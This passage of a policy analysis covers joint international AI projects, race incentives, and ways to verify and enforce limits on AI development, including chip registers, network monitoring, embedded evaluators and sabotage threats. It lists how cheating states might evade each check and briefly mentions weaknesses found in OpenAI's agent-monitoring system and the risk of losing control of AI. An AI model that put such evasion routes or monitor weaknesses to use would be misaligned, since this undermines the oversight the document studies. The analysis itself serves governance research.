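According to the news site Libnanews, the first phase should bring in more than €1 billion, though not all of it in cash. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. They include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, part of a German retail group. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of computing time a year for five years on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI.

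EFAI will consist of two legal bodies. To pool their computing time, the states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a form of organisation that lets EU countries run digital projects jointly. The consortium will own a non-profit European company, which will hire the researchers and choose the projects. Other states can join, and operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

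The promised computing time is large for public research but small for frontier AI. It equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. Axner (2026) counts 30,324 GPUs in the EU's shared supercomputers, with another 27,104 on the way, so EFAI would need about a fifth of the combined total. Each year, it would receive ten times the hours that OpenEuroLLM (2025), an existing project to build European language models, announced for its own work. But if a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, EFAI's annual allowance is worth $200 million, about 7 percent of what Abecassis and colleagues expect one leading training run to cost in 2027.

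The laboratory will work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools that speed up science. The aims that Libnanews reports do not include slower development or safety. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. Poland's deputy digital minister, quoted in Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, wants the world's next AI breakthroughs to happen in Europe.

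European leaders have sent mixed signals about how fast to develop AI. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for frontier developers to pace themselves (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). At the Paris meeting in December, French president Emmanuel Macron said that Europe had no choice but to accelerate and that "we want to win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if von der Leyen wants the leading developers to slow down while Europe catches up, but the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to find that attractive.

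Like Euratom's joint programme, EFAI competes with its own members' companies and with other European projects. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a separate contest to fund one project that will train a frontier model, and the French company Mistral is building computing capacity with ASML.

### The designs side by side

| | MAGIC | US-China laboratory | Intelsat-style coalition | Bridge-power partnership | EFAI |
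|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state, perhaps led by the United States and China | United States and China | United States and partner countries | States other than the United States and China | Seven EU states, open to others |
| Large training runs elsewhere | Illegal | Legal, but both governments fund the joint laboratory | Non-members could continue | Legal | Legal |
| Control | International treaty body | Both governments | Weighted votes | Appointed managers, with oversight by members | Public consortium that owns a non-profit company |
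| Funding | Member states | Both governments | Members' investments, as in Intelsat | Members' money, computing power, data and staff | Public computing time and private pledges |
| Security | Isolated site and compartments | Free exchange between the partners | Intelsat's example doesn't settle this | Computing power kept inside member states where possible | Not yet clear |
| Results | Shared among members | Same base model for both | Returns in line with investment, as in Intelsat | Probably licences for members | Open science, with licence terms undecided |
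| Main reason to join | Safety and a share of the benefits | Avoiding second place | Money and supply chains for the United States, a vote for its partners | Less dependence on foreign AI | Less dependence, at a modest price |

### Whether a shared project would slow the race

If a partnership that excludes the leaders in AI succeeds, it adds another competitor, as Airbus did in aircraft. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership wouldn't need to satisfy shareholders and might attract researchers by being careful, which would push other developers to be more careful too. But its members want to avoid falling behind, so it would face much of the same pressure as a company.

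Supporters have a better reply, that members would gain influence over international rules. Only a government with its own frontier model can offer to slow its development in return for restraint by others. To make the offer credible, the founding treaty could commit the partnership to match any slowdown by the United States and China that it could verify. Without that commitment, supporters are asking other countries to accept a definite increase in competition for the sake of a possible deal later.

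For now, Europe is too far behind for the objection to have much force. Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026) reports, citing a Commission adviser's strategy, that the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35, and Europe, including Britain, two.

A different worry about a project that includes the leaders is that pooling the best researchers could speed up progress. Goldstein and Salib count this as a benefit. They want ideas to flow between American and Chinese scientists as they do between companies in Silicon Valley, so that each side's ideas add to what the other can do.

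If a shared project speeds up development, whether that makes the world more dangerous depends on how the project uses the time it saves. Suppose two rival laboratories each need ten months to build a new model, and each allows two months for safety tests because the other is close behind. If they merge and can build the model in seven months, they could test it for five months and still release it after a year. But if a third laboratory will have a similar model in ten months, the merged project may test for only two months and release in nine.

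MAGIC would ban advanced AI development outside the shared project. The design depends mostly on this ban, and a shared laboratory without one could easily speed up the race. Even a small project can have this effect. If EFAI discovers a better learning method and publishes it, the American companies will be able to use it at once, on far more chips than EFAI has.

### Why a leader would join

Most of these designs offer more to countries that are behind, so the leader has less reason to join. In RAND's example, the winner of the race gets 100 and the loser 40, so a joint laboratory that shared everything equally would give each country 70. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 to it, minus the expected harm to each country from the added danger. If the joint laboratory avoids that danger, the United States should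 join only if it puts the harm above 24. China, with a 10 percent chance, expects at most 46 from racing and should join even if it sees no danger.

An unequal split would be easier for the leader to accept. If the United States received 90 and China 50, the United States would join as long as the danger reduced its expected payoff from racing by more than 4, and China would still do better than by racing. This favors Intelsat's weighted shares over an equal laboratory. The argument fails if China is more optimistic about winning than Washington thinks it should be. If China puts its chance of winning at 50 percent, it expects 70 from racing before accounting for the danger, and will refuse a share of 50 unless it thinks the danger reduces that payoff by more than 20. China might also refuse because the unequal split would leave the United States in a position to dominate it.

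Goldstein and Salib argue that a confident leader underestimates the danger of being ahead. A rival facing permanent defeat may attack, and both sides may lose control of systems they built in a hurry. Hausenloy and colleagues also base their case on the risk of losing control. In the example, both arguments make racing less attractive even to a self-interested leader, but only if its government believes them. In late 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing was acting as if it believed them.

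Companies would need their own reasons to support MAGIC, even if the American government decided to join. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would lose the right to build their most valuable products, and their investors would probably sue or demand compensation. Compensation would add to the cost of the project, but it might win over the lobby best placed to block the treaty.

### Who would control a single project

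Anyone who wanted to rule without opposition would be tempted to take control of a single project that had the world's most powerful AI. MAGIC's supporters answer that many states would control it together under a treaty, and that a few private companies now make the same decisions without consulting anyone. They are right that the alternative may be no safer, since a race won by one company or country would also concentrate power. But a treaty doesn't settle who gives orders in an emergency, and whoever controls Miotti's kill switch could use it against a country that had done nothing wrong.

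The joint American and Chinese laboratory would prevent either country from dominating the other, but together they could still dominate everyone else. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a larger group of partners would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from other countries, because their interests would differ. MAGIC could also be a network of fewer than ten linked laboratories, each setting its own scientific direction. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that having more sites to guard would make security and control harder.

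In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes internal checks for a US government project, without taking a position on whether the project should exist. Congress would set up a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse a new training run. The people who measured the risk would be separate from those responsible for reducing it. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could file a formal complaint that the project had to resolve. The project would also prepare for insiders trying to seize power.

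These checks could work well against a reckless manager, but they would be weaker against a president determined to use the project for personal power. The president could replace or ignore the board, and might have AI systems to do the work of officials who refused to help. An international project could require several governments to approve any change to the board, and that requirement would be harder to get around.

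### One Western project or several

Some American policymakers want to merge the country's leading AI projects, with or without its allies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government might do this without formally nationalising the companies. It could use the Defense Production Act to require them to accept its contracts and to reserve the computing power that frontier training needs, though lawyers dispute whether the Act goes that far.

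The best argument for a merger is that it would let American developers use their lead over China to work on safety. If Chinese models are nine months behind, the United States has some time to spare. But no single American company can use that time, because another American company would overtake it within weeks. A merged project could wait several months and still be ahead of China.

Security is another reason to merge projects. A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined foreign state without government help. The theft of a model could quickly erase the lead. A merged project would have fewer sites to protect, although a thief who got in would find everything in one place.

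The main argument against a merger is the danger of giving one government sole control of the most advanced AI. A merger would also end the competition between companies to find safer methods, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. It could also shorten the American lead over China. Beijing would probably see a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project as an attempt to win outright, and respond with one of its own. If that cut the lead from nine months to three, the United States would have less time for safety work than it has now, and the two countries would trust each other no more when trying to make a deal.

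The purpose Congress gave the project would therefore matter as much as its structure. The Commission wants a programme "dedicated to racing", which would lose the extra time that makes a merger attractive. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's leaders keep the option of abandoning the race if they find they can't build AGI safely, and start work early on ways to verify an international agreement. But officials who had spent tens of billions of dollars to reach AGI first would find it hard to recommend stopping.

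The US government could get much of the benefit of a merger without merging the companies. It could help each company protect its model weights and set one legal limit on how fast they all develop AI, so that none fell behind the others by waiting. This would keep several centres of research and leave no single organisation in charge of the technology. A merger makes more sense if companies would evade the limit, but a government that couldn't enforce the limit on a few companies might also struggle to run them.

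## Detecting and punishing defection

A limit on AI development restrains a company or country only if it expects others to notice a breach and respond in time. How quickly they have to respond depends on how much a cheater could gain.

### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025) set out a simple test in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Two countries have agreed to limit AI development, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and both start racing. Winning that race is worth *V*, the cheat wins with probability *q*, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

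*V* × *q* × (1 − *d*) < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 2, cooperating is worth 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the other country discovers the breach at once, the cheating country gains no head start and has a 50 percent chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the agreement holds. If the cheating country can work in secret until its chance of winning reaches 80 percent, cheating is worth 1.44 and the agreement fails. The agreement becomes unstable once that chance passes 56 percent.

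Gan's model offers a rough way to convert that percentage into time. In it, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If each month of secret work gives the cheat a month's lead, these are the longest detection lags at which the agreement still holds:

| Value of winning | 10% chance of catastrophe | 25% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14 months | 28 months |
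| 2 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 2.2 | About a week | 6 months |
| 2.5 | No lag is short enough | 2 months |

The exact number of months means little, because Gan chose the figure of 2.5 to fit a scenario, and a hidden project would probably have fewer chips than an open one and gain its lead more slowly. But a fairly small rise in the value of winning can reduce the acceptable lag from more than a year to nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which can hide their internal models, face a similar limit.

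The test assigns a value of 0 to both losing the race and a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, because most governments would prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI. The assumption makes agreements look more stable than they are. If losing is worth 0.3, cheating without any head start is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 1.04, and the agreement fails even if detection is immediate.

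Aarne and Petrie also write that the agreement holds no matter how large the head start is if the chance of catastrophe is above 1/*V*, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/*V*. The two formulas agree when winning is worth 2, but if it is worth 4, the chance of catastrophe has to be above 75 percent, not 25.

### Watching chips and data centres

A secret AI project needs chips, a building with enough electricity, a training run and people who know about it. Inspectors could look for any of these.

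In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) of the University of Oxford and other institutions assess which agreements governments could verify. They think governments can already verify a project that pools members' resources. Governments can't yet verify rules about what a rival's data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would still be very hard to verify. Nobody has tested these expert judgments at scale, but they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small sites.

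Chips are probably the easiest thing to count, because few factories can make the most advanced ones. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of factories, chips and data centres. Inspectors could pick chips at random in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with the register. An owner might still send some chips to a secret site and claim they had been lost in transit. The register would also have to account for the many chips already in use.

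Large projects are also hard to hide because of the electricity they use. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would take about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching for hidden data centres with satellite images, including infrared images that show heat, and with records from companies that supply data centre equipment. At known sites, inspectors could compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, and install cameras to watch the chips.

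Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, since an agreement might ban new training but allow continued use of existing models. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while a chip answering users' questions communicates with far fewer others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore allow limits on the speed of connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such limits as promising and hard to fake, but with many drawbacks. Some newer training methods need less communication, and others have a model attempt large numbers of tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

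Harack and colleagues describe a more precise check:

1. Equipment on the data centre's network makes a short digital fingerprint of all the data that passes through. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but changing the data would change the fingerprint.
2. Inspectors later choose some of the fingerprints, and the owner sends the matching data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
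3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprints and check whether the calculations followed the rules. The inspectors see only the result.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop and install the network equipment in as little as several months, though they say the cost and difficulty of using it everywhere are unknown. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the fingerprints instead. Adding new features to chips would take years, because data centres would have to replace their existing chips.

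By mid-2026, engineers were testing parts of such a system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the British engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which monitors network traffic on a single rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes some of the work. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification and that total spending so far is less than £15 million. He wants the British government to support the field, so he has an interest in making it look neglected. But even if actual spending were ten times his figure, it would be less than the $500 million that Abecassis and colleagues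 estimate for one leading training run in 2025.

Aarne and Petrie want to build the checks into new AI chips. Each chip would have a security processor in a protective casing that would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. The processor could report what the chip was doing or block forbidden work. If two rival blocs didn't trust each other's designs, each could supply a processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed.

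If chips blocked forbidden work, a country that found a way around the block would gain a larger advantage than it would if chips only reported violations, because its rival's chips would still be restricted. But if chips only reported violations and the agreement collapsed, both countries could immediately use all their chips to race.

Inspectors would test a random sample of new chips in detail. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. If only one chip were compromised, they would have a 0.1 percent chance of testing it, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised chip might be enough to steal a powerful model.

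| Method | What it could reveal | How a cheat might avoid it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, spying and supplier records | Hidden data centres | Use small sites or ordinary buildings | In use by intelligence agencies, but not for an AI treaty |
| International chip register | Missing chips | Use older chips or report false losses | Proposed |
| Site inspections and cameras | Undeclared or altered equipment | Do the work elsewhere | Routine at nuclear plants, proposed for AI |
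| Network monitoring and recomputation | Forbidden training at declared sites | Use chips outside the monitored network | Prototyped on a small scale |
| Slower connections between chips | Nothing, but they make large training runs harder | Use training methods that need less communication | Proposed |
| Guarantees built into chips | Forbidden work on new chips | Tamper with the chips or use older ones | Proposed, though some components exist |
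| Embedded evaluators | Internal models and safety practices | Restrict what they may see | In use at Anthropic, with narrower pilots at OpenAI |
| Protected whistleblowers | Deception that inspectors miss | Tell few people or intimidate them | Limited legal protection in some places |

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Monitoring chips reveals little about what a company's unreleased models can do. Embedded evaluators could find out by testing the models and talking to staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave office space to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, along with access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them publicly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic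 Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to protect its architecture, but excluding architecture from review would leave a serious gap in a pacing agreement, because a more efficient architecture would let a company develop AI faster without using more chips.

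Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get much larger teams. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. But small teams can find serious faults. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found new weaknesses in it.

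OpenAI's evaluation programme is narrower. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements that OpenAI signed in November with METR and three other organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which is what its rivals would most need to know.

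Payment can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for evaluation work and runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace, without passing on technical secrets. METR would need much broader access at OpenAI to do this, and it would become a more attractive target for spies. Attackers stole one of its access keys and probed its systems in 2026, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

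Employees may know about a breach long before an evaluator finds it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a US government project have a channel for safety complaints. A representative would speak for the employee to keep them anonymous, and leaders would have to resolve the complaint. The law would protect people who reasonably believed that speaking up would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Existing laws may not protect someone who reports a breach of a private pacing agreement, because the breach might be legal.

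Fear of dismissal can also keep staff quiet. Zvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators. In a state project, someone who informed foreign inspectors might face prison for espionage. Harack and colleagues therefore think governments could set up personnel-based checks quickly but shouldn't rely on them alone.

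### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union tested monitoring equipment together while they were rivals. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate hadn't ratified the treaty, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit. The Soviets wanted to measure explosions from a distance with seismometers. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which required access to the other side's test site.

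In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September. For both explosions, scientists estimated the yield in two ways, from seismic waves and with a cable buried near the bomb. In 1990 the two governments agreed on verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that allowed either method, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. Because the cable ran close to the bomb, the rules also let the host use devices that kept the equipment from picking up design secrets.

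Milton considers the experiment crucial to the development and adoption of nuclear verification. It probably helped, because each side could see the other's equipment work on its own territory. But relations were already improving, and the two countries had signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, so the experiment was not the only cause.

American and Chinese engineers could try something similar with a small group of chips in each country. The hosts would run both permitted and forbidden work and try to disguise the forbidden work, while the visitors tried to detect it. A country could also begin alone. In 1988 and 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Success with a few chips wouldn't show that either country had declared all its data centres. One hidden training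 run might also matter a great deal, whereas a nuclear test slightly above 150 kilotons mattered little between countries that already had thousands of nuclear weapons.

### Limits to better monitoring

Secret projects become easier to hide as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. If that number halves every year, after five years the 29,000-chip training run would need only about 900 chips and little more than 1 megawatt, which an ordinary factory could conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors may be unable to safely exempt even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips, because developers may learn to train one model across many of them.

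Secret projects are a bigger problem for a complete halt than for a pacing agreement. If everyone else has stopped, even a small secret project can take the lead. If rivals are still advancing slowly, with the same algorithms and far more chips, a secret project has to be larger to overtake them, which makes it easier to find.

Inspection can also expose the secrets of countries that comply. A map of every large data centre would help an enemy decide what to attack. The Soviets had a similar fear about the nuclear inspections the Americans proposed in 1946. Companies worry about revealing their training methods, and armies about revealing what they use AI for. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. They also want researchers to study data centres built into shipping containers, which inspectors could check and monitor even after an army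 moved them to an undisclosed place. The neutral data centre would reduce what inspectors learn, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't found a way into it.

Sharing a model with more partners gives thieves more places to steal it from. A thief can copy the model without removing the original, and inspections cannot recover the stolen copy. Pakistan likewise kept the centrifuge designs that Khan took from Urenco's Dutch contractor.

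### Penalties at home and abroad

A government can fine a domestic developer or take away its permission to train or sell models. To deter cheating, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of catching the cheat. If a secret lead is worth $10 billion and regulators catch half of all cheats, the fine has to be above $20 billion. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. Suspending a licence could cost a company much more, but the US has no federal licence for frontier AI.

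The US government would also struggle to find violations. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. The White House Accord, which has no penalties, doesn't fill this gap. Even with better laws, a government that sees its leading AI company as an asset against China might hesitate to shut it down.

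Cutting off access to chips is the most developed penalty between countries. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad requires American suppliers to get permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use substantial computing power, VOA's Ukrainian service reported. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Exports to five countries where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, also need licences. China's foreign ministry said the measures broke agreements between the two countries.

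US chip export controls currently apply to China whether or not it restrains its AI development, so they give it no reason to show restraint. The United States could use them to enforce an agreement by selling China chips while it complied and stopping if it cheated. But chips already delivered would keep working for years, and an agreement might not survive a head start of more than a few months.

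Chips that needed regular authorisation would allow a faster penalty. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, a chip's operating rules expire unless an agreed group of governments renews them. Installing such chips would give other countries some power to switch off a country's AI industry, so its government would probably refuse unless they accepted the same risk.

The United States would also need help from other countries. In November, it and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories don't include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, the home of ASML. China can retaliate because it refines most of the rare earth metals that other countries' industries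 need.

Countries could also stop sharing technology with a cheat or close their markets to its companies. These sanctions have to work before the cheat wins. In the example where cheating is worth 1.44, an immediate penalty of 0.45 would be enough to deter it. If other countries could punish the cheat only after it had lost the race, which happens 18 percent of the time, the penalty would have to be almost 2.5, which is more than the value of winning.

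Returning to racing is the simplest penalty, and the only one in Aarne and Petrie's test. It doesn't require a court, but it also hurts the country that imposes it, so that country might overlook minor violations. A cheat could exploit this by breaking the agreement a little at a time. Milder penalties would be easier to use. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust, although discovering one secret data centre would make other countries wonder how many more there were.

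### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. They could begin with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. Unlike most sanctions, sabotage could stop a defector before it achieved dominance.

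But a state that can't tell a limited attack from the start of a war may respond as if it were at war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who share Goldstein and Salib's fear of a preventive war, think deterrence might offer an alternative to racing, but only if governments design it carefully.

Sabotage may also only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed around 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

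False alarms make sabotage more dangerous. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country is cheating, and monitoring catches 90 percent of cheats but wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest countries. Among 1,000 such countries, monitoring would catch 45 of the 50 cheats and wrongly accuse about 48 of the 950 honest countries, so more than half the alarms would be false. An alarm that unreliable might justify an extra inspection, but not an attack.

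### Who judges a great power

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and management. The network's findings could be more credible than those of one country's intelligence service. But Lee and Hedlin note that China divides responsibility for AI among several agencies and has no specialised central safety body like the American testing centre. The institutes also depend on governments that might not accept an unwelcome finding.

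Someone would still have to decide on the penalty. Suppose three governments had to renew the rules on everyone's chips. If any two could decide, they could join forces against the third, but if all three had to agree, any one could block the others. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same choice when they argued over the veto in 1946. The United States and China haven't yet got that far. According to VOA, their planned emergency channel for serious AI incidents wasn't operating in mid-November 2026.

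Great powers have sometimes faced consequences for breaking arms agreements, but these have been slow to come. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated a treaty on missile defence. The United States refused to complete a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviets dismantled the radar, and in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 without changing Russian policy.

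The Soviet Union gave way partly because it wanted the next treaty. A great power is likely to accept punishment only if it still wants something from the country punishing it. In AI, that could be chips, technology or continued restraint by its rival. But these disputes lasted five or six years, which would be far too long if a few months' lead could decide the race. An agreement on AI would therefore have to specify in advance what counts as evidence of a breach and what the other parties may do about it, so that they could respond while the violator still had something to lose.
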